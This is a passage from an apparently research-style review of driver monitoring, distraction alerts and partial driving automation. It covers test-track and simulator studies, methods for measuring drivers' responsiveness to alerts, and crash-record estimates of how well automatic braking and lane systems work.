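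The comparison between Ford and GM is the most informative, because both systems allow hands-free driving on some roads. Ford owners were slightly more willing than GM owners to keep their hands off on the empty road, but less willing beside the trailers. A difference in how much the two groups like hands-free driving in general wouldn't explain both results. But Nissan owners were less willing than Tesla owners in every situation, so the difference between those two groups may have more to do with the owners than with the systems.

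Participants also reported only what they would do, and someone watching a video of a weaving trailer can easily guess the responsible answer. A stronger test would be to lend people the same model of car, randomly assign whether lane centring stays on when they steer, and record what they do with their hands.

### Looking at the road without being ready to act

Volvo researchers tested how well people supervise a car that drives almost perfectly. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examines the second and third experiments, which involved 76 drivers, in detail.

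A safety driver in the back seat acted as the automation, and the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The researchers told participants to supervise throughout and intervene when necessary, and gave objects in the lane as an example of what the system couldn't handle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about 60 metres away. The participants' car neither braked nor gave a warning.

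Drivers had enough time to avoid a crash. At 70 km/h, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 24 metres, which leaves nearly 2 seconds to react. Drivers also had a brief view of the object from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before reaching it. Half of them showed surprise more than 7 seconds before reaching the object, but they typically didn't start to steer until about 1.5 seconds before it.

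Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object with their eyes on it. Drivers who looked away too long or too often saw a message telling them to watch the road. Thirty of the 76 also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and if they let go, they got a message after 5 seconds and a sound after 10. Victor and colleagues report that these reminders kept eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but did not prevent the crashes.

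| Drivers | Number | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| High trust in the automation | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Every driver who crashed had reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation. Some crashed without ever touching the wheel, and about half never steered. According to an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

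Trust may not have caused the crashes, because drivers rated their trust after the event, when they knew whether they had crashed. The groups were also too small to detect a moderate benefit from the hands-on requirement. All 76 drivers used the automation, so we don't know how many people driving manually would have hit the object.

A driver can watch a hazard and still wait for the car to deal with it. Nearly all the drivers were looking at the road in the last 2 seconds, so a gaze camera would have classed them as attentive. With p close to zero, a system following the expected-cost rule would have stayed silent. Managers in control rooms made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reminder can likewise get a driver to look ahead without making them ready to steer.

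Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. Shared steering is one way to make that clear, although they did not test it. Pipkorn and colleagues think a warning at the moment of danger would also have helped by prompting drivers to react sooner, so keeping drivers involved and alerting them may work best together.

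### The case for hands-free driving with a camera

Manufacturers that sell hands-free systems rely on a camera to confirm that the driver is watching. A report published by VDA, the German car industry's association, describes this use of cameras in cars sold in the United States, at a time when Germany did not allow hands-free supervision. The argument for cameras is that safe supervision depends mainly on the eyes, and a camera measures where they point much more directly than a steering-wheel sensor does.

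The Volvo experiments give this some support, since drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't. Hands-on rules also often fail in practice. In the owner survey, about two-thirds of Nissan owners and four-fifths of Tesla owners said they drove with both hands off the wheel at least sometimes, although their systems required hands on.

A camera may also show, over the course of a drive, whether the driver is disengaged. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues studied how drivers behaved in the half hour before the Volvo conflict. Those who later crashed tended to look at the road too little, stare at one part of it, or respond slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined these three signs was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. A car with an eye tracker could run the algorithm during a drive and reduce or switch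 off the assistance when the driver seemed disengaged. The algorithm was based on few crashes, so it still needs testing on other drivers.

Some designers defend systems that switch off when the driver steers, arguing that this avoids mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about whether the automation is on. The survey is evidence against this argument, because most Tesla and GM owners wrongly thought their lane centring stayed on when they steered.

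### When hands on the wheel help

Newer experiments suggest that the value of holding the wheel depends on what goes wrong. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) tested drivers' reactions when partial automation failed without warning. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car drifted across the lane boundary. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 150 metres in the extra 4.8 seconds.

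This is consistent with the Volvo result. When the car steers wrongly, a driver whose hands are on the wheel may feel the change and can correct it at once. When an object appears ahead, the car is still steering smoothly, so the driver feels nothing wrong through the wheel and has to decide to overrule a system that seems to be working. Pipkorn and colleagues had suggested that hands on the wheel might help more when the car steers wrongly.

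Partial automation can also delay drivers' reactions to a hazard even when they see it just as early. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 miles an hour, both manually and with hands-free partial automation that could not detect hazards. When a pedestrian crossed or an oncoming car turned in front of them, drivers spotted the hazard about equally early in both conditions, but they reacted 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later with the automation on. At that speed, a car travels about 13 metres in one second.

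Boredom is an unlikely explanation for the delay, because something potentially dangerous happened about once a minute. The instructions may have contributed, because participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking or steering switched it off. This gave them a reason to wait until they were sure they needed to act. Owners of systems that switch off in this way may hesitate for the same reason. Lee and colleagues had no group that supervised the automation with hands on the wheel, so they can't say how much of the delay came from hands-free driving.

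### How much there is for the driver to do

Even a system that shares the steering can leave the driver idle. Mueller and colleagues say that most current systems allow the driver to steer but don't require it, and that people mostly use them on straight roads, where the driver has little to do but make tiny corrections. Some owners wouldn't steer or hold the wheel in any of the videos. A system that required constant participation might get them involved, but the researchers say it is unclear how to design one for long, straight stretches of road.

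Making the automation less capable would give drivers more to do. Pipkorn and colleagues expect people to steer more and trust the car less if it kept its lane less precisely. But Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Others argue that reliable systems are safer because drivers can predict them. Shared steering could satisfy both sides if the car stayed precise but needed the driver's hands to keep going.

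Buyers may not want to be kept involved in the driving. In each group of owners, 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle things on its own, and 13% to 18% preferred to be involved in the steering. A manufacturer that asks more of its drivers therefore risks losing them to one that asks less, unless regulators or safety ratings require every manufacturer to keep drivers involved.

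## Whether responsiveness can be measured and whether it lasts

Only fitted intervention requires estimating in advance how each driver responds to alerts. Keeping drivers involved requires no such estimate, and neither does a single rule, which gives every driver the same alert. With escalation, the car gives an alert and then checks how the driver responds. Fitted intervention therefore works only if a car can measure responsiveness and the measurement stays roughly accurate for long enough to be useful.

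HMIway-env assumes that a driver's responsiveness can be measured and that it lasts. In the simulator, responsiveness depends on η, a fixed parameter that researchers set. A real car would have to estimate the driver's responsiveness, which may change.

### Why looking up after an alert proves little

Responsiveness is how much an alert raises the chance that a driver looks up, so measuring it requires knowing how often the driver looks up without one. In DeCastro and colleagues' four-driver model, Homer recovers at the next step 100% of the time when an alert is in effect, Lisa 81% and Bart 21%. Without an alert, Lisa recovers 80% of the time, and Homer and Bart 20%. The alert therefore adds 80 percentage points for Homer and one point each for Lisa and Bart.

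If the car attributed all of Lisa's recoveries to its alerts, it would alert her unnecessarily. With the illustrative costs from the expected-cost rule and a hazard chance of 0.05, ignoring her unaided recoveries would put the expected loss at 10 for silence and 2.9 for an alert, so the car would alert her. Counting them lowers the expected loss from silence to 2, so the car should stay silent.

The difference also depends on how long the car waits before checking. Homer's 80-point difference is for a single step of a fifth of a second. Over two seconds, he has an 89% chance of recovering at least once without any alert, so an alert can add at most 11 points. Over a minute, it would add almost nothing. Any figure for responsiveness therefore needs a time limit, and the sensible limit is the time the driver has left to avoid a crash.

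To measure the effect of an alert, a car has to choose at random whether to alert the driver or stay silent, then compare many moments of each kind. If it stayed silent only when the road was clear, for example, the comparison would mix the effect of the alert with the effect of road conditions.

### How many moments it takes

Suppose a driver looks up in time with probability a when the car is silent and b when it gives an alert. The number of moments of each kind that a car needs is roughly:

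n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

The 7.85 is based on the usual statistical standards of a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is.

| Looks up without an alert | Looks up with an alert | Alerted moments needed | Silent moments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 10 |
| 20% | 40% | About 80 | About 80 |
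| 20% | 30% | About 290 | About 290 |
| 80% | 81% | About 25,000 | About 25,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as much data. A car could identify Homer within a few days, but it could never confirm that an alert adds one point for Lisa.

The car only needs to detect effects large enough to justify an alert. In the example above, each extra point of recovery reduces the expected loss by 0.1 and an alert adds a loss of 1, so alerting Lisa is worthwhile only if it adds more than 10 points. About 300 moments of each kind would usually be enough to rule out an effect that large. Telling two drivers apart takes more data than measuring the same effect in one. If alerts raise one driver's chance of recovery from 20% to 40% and don't change another's, the car needs about 140 moments of each kind from each driver to show that they differ.

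These counts are based on the optimistic assumption that every moment is independent. Five glances at a phone during one text conversation give the car less information than five glances on different days.

Collecting the data could take years. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of cars with a camera that watches for distraction during ordinary driving. In the previous 30 days, 56% had received six or fewer alerts, and 28% ten or more. At six a month, a car would need more than two years to collect 160 moments, enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, and it would have to stay silent in half of them. A car could speed this up by including shorter looks away, which are more common but less dangerous.

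A manufacturer could combine data from thousands of cars to learn the average driver's responsiveness within days. Each car could start from that average and adjust as it gathered evidence about its own driver. For the first months, the same rule would in effect apply to everyone.

### Whether a car may stay silent on purpose

Health researchers already run experiments of this kind. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth*, proposed a trial design for phone apps that send people prompts when they might help. The software decides at random whether to send each possible prompt, so one participant may be randomized hundreds or thousands of times. The researchers then compare what people do shortly after a prompt with what they do when none is sent. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*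 (2026) covers sample sizes for trials that compare several kinds of prompt on a yes-or-no result. A car that chose among a chime, a vibration and silence, and recorded whether the driver looked up, would need that version.

Withholding an alert from a driver who is reading a message might cause harm, unlike withholding a prompt to go for a walk. The driver's consent doesn't settle the matter, because about 60% of the people who die in US distraction crashes are not the distracted driver.

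The best reply to concerns about withholding alerts in a trial is that most distracted driving already happens without them. Cox and colleagues point out that drivers in the United States usually can't turn on camera monitoring except during partial automation. A trial that added alerts at random to ordinary driving would give those drivers more warnings than they get now and take none away.

Researchers could also withhold alerts only at safe moments. Under the expected-cost rule, if the car knows the driver is distracted and an alert works 90% of the time, alerting is better than silence only when the chance of a hazard is above about one in 900. Below that, the annoyance of an alert outweighs its benefit, so silence is the better choice. Collision alerts and emergency braking could stay on throughout. However, the trial would then measure responsiveness only on quiet roads, where a driver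 has some reason to ignore a reminder. The same driver might react differently with a lorry ahead, which is when responsiveness matters.

The law limits what a trial could do in Europe. Larkin (2026), in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles*, reports that the July deadline has passed, so a new car that gave no alert by the legal limit would break the rule. But the limit is a maximum, so a trial could vary the timing of alerts and still give every driver the legal warning. A car could alert the driver at either 2 or 3.5 seconds, chosen at random, and researchers could compare how often the driver looks up between those two times.

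If a car always alerts at 3.5 seconds, a simpler method might be to compare how often the driver looks up just before the alert and just after it. This fails once drivers learn the timing, because many will look up a moment early to avoid the alert.

### How alerts change the evidence

Randomly withholding alerts also helps with the problem, raised by Feng, that prompted glances can make a driver seem more attentive than they are. The camera records prompted and spontaneous glances in the same way, so software that predicts where drivers look could remain accurate while its predictions became less useful for judging whether the driver understood the road.

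Homer is never distracted when an alert is always in effect. If a car treated his attentiveness as a trait of his rather than an effect of the alerts, it would stop the alerts as unnecessary, and he would go back to being distracted 80% of the time.

Feng's remedy starts with researchers recording the policy behind each silence as well as each alert. The policy is the rule or probabilities the software was using. This record matters because a car might give alerts mostly in heavy traffic, where drivers tend to look up anyway. Drivers would then look up more often after alerts than after silences, even if the alerts had no effect.

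| Traffic | Alerted moments | Driver looked up | Silent moments | Driver looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 90 | 54 | 10 | 6 |
| Light | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 100 | 24 |

Drivers look up 60% of the time in heavy traffic and 20% of the time in light traffic, with or without an alert. But when the data for both conditions are combined, alerts appear to raise the figure from 24% to 56%.

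If the car has recorded that it gave alerts in 90% of heavy-traffic moments and 10% of light-traffic ones, researchers can correct the mistake. They weight each moment by one divided by the chance of the choice the car made, so each of the 10 silent moments in heavy traffic counts ten times. Both totals then come to 40%, and the apparent effect disappears. This works only if the car sometimes stayed silent in heavy traffic, because otherwise there are no silent moments there to compare with the alerts.

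Feng adds that researchers should test a model on types of alert it was not trained on, as well as on new drivers. A model trained on responses to a chime may fail when the car starts asking questions, because a question takes more of the driver's time and attention. The records should also include the software version, so that researchers can tell whether a change in the driver's responses followed a software change.

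### What the monitoring gets wrong

All of this assumes that the car can detect when the driver is distracted and when attention returns. TRL's *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review* reports that people in the industry think camera performance has improved greatly within two or three years, partly because developers have much more training data. Developers still find it hard to make a system that works for everybody, given sunglasses, facial hair, masks and awkward light. Celona et al. (2026) write that models trained in laboratories, simulators or one particular car often fail when the cabin, the driver's posture or the camera angle is different.

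Even specialised equipment can measure gaze inaccurately on real roads. Engel and Flohr (2026), in *From Laboratory to Road*, had a driver wearing eye-tracking glasses look at the number plates of other vehicles. Over 41 scenes, the glasses were wrong by 4.58 degrees on average, and the error varied between sessions. At 30 metres, that is about 2.4 metres, enough to confuse a cyclist with the parked car beside them. An error of this size would seldom matter for detecting that a driver is looking at their lap, but it would matter a lot for deciding whether they had seen a particular hazard. The study had only one driver, and the cameras built into cars may be more or less accurate.

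Owners' reports suggest that the cameras rarely miss distraction but sometimes raise false alarms. In Cox and colleagues' survey, 84% of those who used the Subaru system agreed that it could tell when they were looking at the road, and only 9% thought it had failed to give an alert when it could have. But 12% said they were never distracted when an alert came. Some blamed alerts on shifting in their seat or scratching their face.

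Owners' judgments about which alerts are false are also not fully reliable. When owners were asked what they were doing when they got an alert they thought was false, 37% said they were looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, which is distraction by most definitions. The most common answer, at 52%, was changing lanes. The system suspends its distraction alerts while the turn signal is on, so some of these drivers may not have signalled. Only 1.7% of the owners whom Subaru emailed completed the survey, and most were men over 60.

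Errors like these distort any estimate of responsiveness. Suppose that alerts raise a distracted driver's chance of looking up from 20% to 40%, but that in a quarter of the moments the camera flags, the driver is already watching the road. Those moments count as successes with or without an alert. The measured figures become 40% and 55%, so the effect appears to be 15 points instead of 20. To detect it, the car needs about 170 moments with an alert and 170 without, instead of 80 of each. If the camera makes more of these errors when a driver wears sunglasses, that driver will seem less responsive than another who reacts in the same way.

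Detection might be more accurate if it were fitted to each driver. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) had four men wear a wristband that measured heart rate, sweating, temperature and movement while they supervised a partially automated car on public highways. Software sorted 30-second stretches of these signals into four levels of awareness. It was right 92.68% of the time when trained on data from the same driver and 54% when trained on data from several.

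The gap is probably overstated. Each stretch began only 3 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring stretches shared 27 seconds of data, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing. The software could therefore score well by recognising a test stretch almost identical to one in its training data. Each man took part in only one session, so the study didn't test whether a personal model still works the next day.

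### A month with Autopilot

The most detailed evidence on whether drivers' responses last comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month each to 14 people who had never used partial automation.

At the time, Tesla's Autopilot judged attention only by whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, the screen showed a small icon, a message and a flashing blue light. A tone came next, then two tones, and finally a continuous sound while the car slowed down and made steering assistance unavailable for the rest of the trip. The software could skip stages.

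The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. They ended 98% of the reminders at the first, silent stage. Seventy-two escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
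| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time for a driver with hands off to touch the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Drivers already touching the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

Drivers ended the reminders sooner as the weeks went by, and far fewer reminders escalated, so a car that measured responsiveness by its own alerts would record an improvement. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put a hand back in week 4 as in week 1. The reminders may have got shorter because drivers had learned which small movement would end them.

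Meanwhile, drivers spent more time doing other things. The researchers coded the video from 10 seconds before each reminder to 10 seconds after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and last weeks. The share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

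The reminder could take a driver's eyes off the road because it appeared on the car's central screen. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% after it. Most of the drop during the reminder came from drivers looking at the screen.

Some drivers who seemed to disobey the reminders may have been confused, believing they were already doing what the message asked. In about half of the first-stage reminders that the researchers could code, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video.

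The study didn't withhold reminders at random, so it can't measure the drivers' responsiveness in the strict sense. It describes only what they did around reminders, and some of the changes may come from getting used to a new car. Gaze data are missing for about a third of the first-stage reminders because of sunglasses and darkness. Still, all but one of the measures in the table changed within a month, and many cars would need longer than that to collect 160 moments.

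### Obeying the alert and staying distracted

In HMIway-env, a driver who recovers after an alert counts as attentive. But the Autopilot drivers often did what the reminder required and carried on with what they were doing. They spent 26% of their time on unrelated activities before a first-stage reminder and 23% after it. They usually ended reminders by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee, and 14% of the time by turning a dial on it. A model with a single acceptance state cannot represent a driver who answers the alert without returning their attention to the road. It would need separate states for satisfying the sensor and for attention, with the alert affecting each to a different degree.

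In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, attributes this behavior to training. Drivers who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do just that. An alert that stops only when the driver looks at the road is harder to satisfy by habit, though a quick glance may be enough.

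Drivers may also come to rely on alerts as a timer for looking up. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned, after fairly brief use, to sense when the next reminder would come. Suppose that before using the system, a driver looks up in time in 60% of cases without an alert and 90% with one, a difference of 30 points. After a few months, the driver has stopped bothering to look up until the chime, so the unaided figure falls to 20% while the figure with an alert stays at 90%. Measured responsiveness has risen to 70 points, but the driver is worse off whenever the alert fails. If the car adapted to the driver using this measure, it would wrongly register the change as an improvement in its alerts.

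*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, suggests that distractibility also changes. It gives detailed figures for the Volvo Pilot Assist trial, whose drivers were often more distracted with the automation on. The table shows the share of time drivers spent handling a phone, the car's controls, food or something else.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
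|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

A profile based on the first two weeks would have underestimated the distraction of groups A and B by a factor of three. But in the second half, group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes, so a few trips could explain the increase. Group C was distracted about a third of the time throughout, and its results are based on far more driving. The groups also drove with different software, and group C had training that stressed the system's benefits.

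Lockouts seem to be common outside experiments too. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that about 40% of regular users of Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise said their system had at some point switched off and refused to restart during a drive. The full paper, Mueller and colleagues' survey of 604 owners, gives 44% for Super Cruise and 39% for Autopilot. Some of these were not real lockouts, since twenty people described an ordinary interruption, such as the system cutting out in bad weather or when they steered. Only 33 of the 200 Super Cruise users and 15 of the 202 Autopilot users named distraction or inattention as the cause, which gives a more cautious minimum of about 16% and 7%.

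Among owners who were doing something else when an Autopilot reminder came, 36% said the reminders had led them to do such things less often, and 19% said more often. A few had found ways to fool the sensor, such as strapping a water bottle to the wheel.

### Whether drivers differ in a lasting way

The owners' answers suggest that the same reminders may affect people in opposite ways, as the Toyota researchers found when warnings made some drivers slow down and more impulsive drivers speed up. But the owners were describing their own behaviour, and the Toyota data came from driving at traffic lights. Neither study retested the same people later to see whether the difference lasted.

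The Autopilot study followed drivers over time but could not show how they differed in their response. Its statistical models gave each driver a separate starting level and assumed that everyone changed by the same amount from week to week. That is reasonable with 14 people, though it leaves out the variation that matters for fitting a system to each driver. Only one driver stood out, with 12 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues report that this driver also responded faster as the month went on, so the lockouts may not reflect a lasting trait.

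Drivers can differ consistently in their habits without differing consistently in how they respond to a change. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) describes a simulator experiment on how people drive among automated trucks. Consistent differences between drivers explained 52% to 61% of the variation in the main driving measures, while the experimental conditions explained 2% to 10%. But the researchers found no significant differences between drivers in how strongly they reacted to the number of trucks. The experiment tested reactions to trucks rather than alerts, and it was small, so it could have missed real differences. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a driver who always follows closely will also always ignore chimes.

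None of these studies compares moments with and without an alert for the same drivers on two occasions. Lasting differences in responsiveness are plausible, but nobody seems to have demonstrated them.

### An experiment that could settle it

The experiment still needed is a micro-randomized trial, run twice. Each time a driver looked away for 2 seconds on a fairly clear road, the car would randomly either give an alert or stay silent. It would record the traffic, the probability it had assigned to each option, and what the driver did. The main outcome should be whether the driver looked back at the road in time and was still watching it 10 seconds later, with the phone down. Counting only the first glance would have the same flaw as relying on the steering-wheel sensor.

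After a few months, the same drivers would repeat the procedure, and researchers could check whether those who gained most from alerts in the first round also gained most in the second. With 80 moments of each kind per round, a driver's measured responsiveness would have a standard error of about 7 points. Because of this error, if drivers truly differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between the two rounds would be only about 0.67 even if nobody had changed. If the true correlation were 0.5, the measured one would be about 0.33. Roughly 40 drivers would be enough to tell these two cases apart, though a real trial would need more because some people look away far less often than others.

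The trial should include a separate group of drivers who never receive alerts. If alerts teach people to wait for a chime, the other drivers will look up unaided less and less often, and only a comparison with this group would show it.

In a final stage, half of the drivers would get alerts timed to their own measured responsiveness, and the other half would get the standard timing. This stage would be worth running if the correlation between rounds were high. If it were close to zero, a car would do better to use the average responsiveness for everyone, adjust to where the driver is currently looking, and intervene if the driver doesn't respond to an alert.

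## Whether alerts and automatic action prevent crashes

In Volvo's test-track experiments, 28% of drivers hit an object they were looking at. Getting a driver's eyes back on the road therefore does not always prevent a crash, and none of the trials of distraction alerts described so far counted crashes.

The reason is mostly practical. By the earlier estimate, a car has a 9% chance of striking another vehicle from behind over 11.5 years, or about 0.8% a year. Suppose researchers randomly gave alerts to half of a group of cars and counted such crashes for a year. By the formula used earlier to measure responsiveness, they would need about 6,000 cars with alerts and 6,000 without to detect a halving of the crash rate, and about 190,000 of each to detect a 10% reduction.

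Because crashes are rare, researchers tend to measure things that happen more often. People look away from the road so frequently that a study of a few dozen drivers can show whether an alert shortens their glances, but not whether shorter glances prevent crashes. Near misses and signs of poor control, such as hard braking or wandering within the lane, are more closely related to crashes, but they can mislead. A driver who brakes hard in response to an alert adds to the count of hard stops even though the alert worked. Crash records contain the outcome that matters, but buyers and manufacturers, not researchers, decide which cars have which systems, and the records rarely show whether a system was on.

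### Distraction alerts in the simulator

A US government project compared alerts during a drive with feedback afterwards. Lee, Moeckli and colleagues (2013), in *Distraction Detection and Mitigation Through Driver Feedback*, had 36 people drive a simulator while doing tasks such as following a moving bug on a touchscreen or using a voice-operated flight menu. On a later drive, a sound and flashing lights on the windscreen alerted 12 of them when they were distracted. Another 12 got a report after each part of the drive, with video of their mistakes while distracted. The other 12 got no feedback.

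The alerts reduced drivers' focus on the road. They improved lane keeping only during the hardest visual task and on the most demanding road. Drivers who got reports took shorter glances away from the road and kept their lane better during the bug task, but did worse while using the flight menu or tuning the radio. Neither the alerts nor the reports changed how willing people were to do distracting things in future.

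The alerts may have done poorly because a flashing light gives a busy driver one more thing to deal with, a risk that Lee and colleagues raise. But each group had only 12 people, the groups already differed before the feedback began, and the system is now old.

Bassani, Catani and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver monitoring technologies improve the driving behaviour of distracted drivers?*, tested a camera device that drivers can buy and fit themselves. It beeped within 2 seconds of the driver looking down, and after 3 seconds a recorded voice told them to look ahead. Forty-two people drove a simulated Italian motorway. Fourteen only drove, 14 also did arithmetic on a tablet beside the wheel, and 14 did the arithmetic with the device running. The researchers told this last group to finish the sums whatever the device told them, so the study did not test whether an alert would make someone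 stop using the tablet.

Drivers who did sums without the device slowed down and wandered more within their lane. Those with the device kept their lane much better but drove faster. Slowing down is one way distracted drivers compensate for the risk, so the alerts may have replaced one danger with another. Similarly, in the Toyota researchers' simulator, the driver who responded best to alerts also came closest to hitting the car ahead. People who had used the device also reacted more slowly in a computer test after the drive than before it.

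None of the 42 drivers crashed, which is not surprising because together they drove only about 1,000 km. Bassani and colleagues also cite a 2013 field test in ordinary traffic, in which a seat that vibrated when the driver was distracted did not significantly change where drivers looked overall.

Lorry and bus fleets could provide better evidence, because a company can choose at random which of its many vehicles give alerts. Comparing a fleet's crashes before and after it installs cameras is not enough. If a fleet that averages 50 crashes a year buys cameras after an unlucky year with 64, it should expect about 50 the next year even if the cameras do nothing, which would look like a 22% reduction. A trial would also have to separate the effect of the alerts from that of any coaching by managers who watch the video, since drivers may behave differently because someone is watching.

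### Collision alerts compared with automatic braking

There are enough crash records to make a direct comparison for hazard alerts. The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the US transport department pays for the partnership, the non-profit MITRE does the analysis, and the members decide by consensus. The carmakers therefore have a say in what PARTS studies, and the published results do not identify individual brands.

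In the first study, from 2022, cars with only a forward-collision alert struck another vehicle from behind 16% less often than cars without one, Carscoops reported. Cars with both the alert and automatic braking did so 49% less often. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 19% and 53%. Autoblog (2022) reported that an IIHS study of pickup trucks with automatic braking found a 43% reduction in crashes.

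Adding automatic braking to an alert prevented about 39% of the crashes that remained with the alert alone. This supports allowing cars to act without the driver's cooperation. However, the cars with automatic braking may have differed from the alert-only cars in other ways, such as age and sensor quality.

The 16% is also a rough estimate of r in the expected-cost rule, the chance that an alert brings a driver back in time, averaged over real emergencies. It is a share of the crashes that would have happened without an alert, so it already leaves out drivers who would have recovered unaided. An r of 0.16 is much closer to the 0.01 assumed for Bart, who ignores almost every alert, than to the 0.9 assumed for Homer. But the estimate mixes distracted drivers with people who were watching the road and following too closely, and some drivers may have had the alert switched off.

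PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers and 21.2 million crashes in 16 US states. It has no separate figure for collision alerts, because few newer cars have the alert without automatic braking. The table shows how much each system reduced the type of crash it is meant to prevent. For pedestrian braking, the first column includes only crashes with at least a possible injury.

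| System | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking with collision alert | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Pedestrian braking | 8.5% | 8% | 10% |
| Lane-departure alert only | 2% (not significant) | 5% (not significant) | Not significant |
| Lane-departure alert and lane keeping | 5% | 9% | Not significant |
| Alert, lane keeping and lane centring | 4% | 11% | 12% |

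Braking for other vehicles is by far the most effective of these systems, and the reduction rose from 45.5% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for those from 2021 to 2023. PARTS suggests that the benefit is smaller for the most serious crashes because many of them involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle.

The lane results are less clear. The alert alone had no significant effect, while the versions that also steer reduced crashes a little. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the study doesn't establish that steering works better than the alert.

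### How researchers get an effect from crash records

PARTS doesn't know how far each car in this study travelled, so it uses the number of times cars were hit from behind to stand in for distance. A car that spends more time in traffic will be hit from behind more often, whether or not it has automatic braking. Suppose cars without automatic braking struck another vehicle 200 times and were themselves hit from behind 200 times, a ratio of 1. If cars with it struck another vehicle 50 times and were hit from behind 100 times, their ratio is 0.5, so the estimated reduction in striking another vehicle is 50%.

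The method assumes that automatic braking doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind. But needless braking could cause more of these crashes, which would make the system look better than it is. If automatic braking made a car 5% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction would be about 47% instead of 49%. PARTS says that studies using mileage support the assumption, and in 2025 it published one that used each vehicle's actual mileage for some types of car.

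The assumption is weaker for lane systems. Cars mostly get hit from behind in traffic, while they more often run off the road in rural areas with high speed limits. If people with a lane system drive more on country roads, the system could look worse even if it works.

The studies also count a system as present if the factory installed it, whether or not the driver used it. Drivers use lane keeping less than other kinds of assistance, which probably lowers its measured effect. If only half of drivers kept it on, a 5% reduction across all cars with the system would mean about a 10% reduction for those who used it, assuming users and non-users were otherwise alike. Automatic braking is on by default, so its measured effect is probably closer to its effect when in use.

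PARTS adjusted for other differences between cars and drivers, including whether the police recorded the driver as distracted. It lists age, alcohol or drugs, weather and the road surface among the factors that changed how well automatic braking worked, but not distraction. One would expect this of a system that brakes without checking the driver's attention. However, police often miss distraction, so real differences could be hidden.

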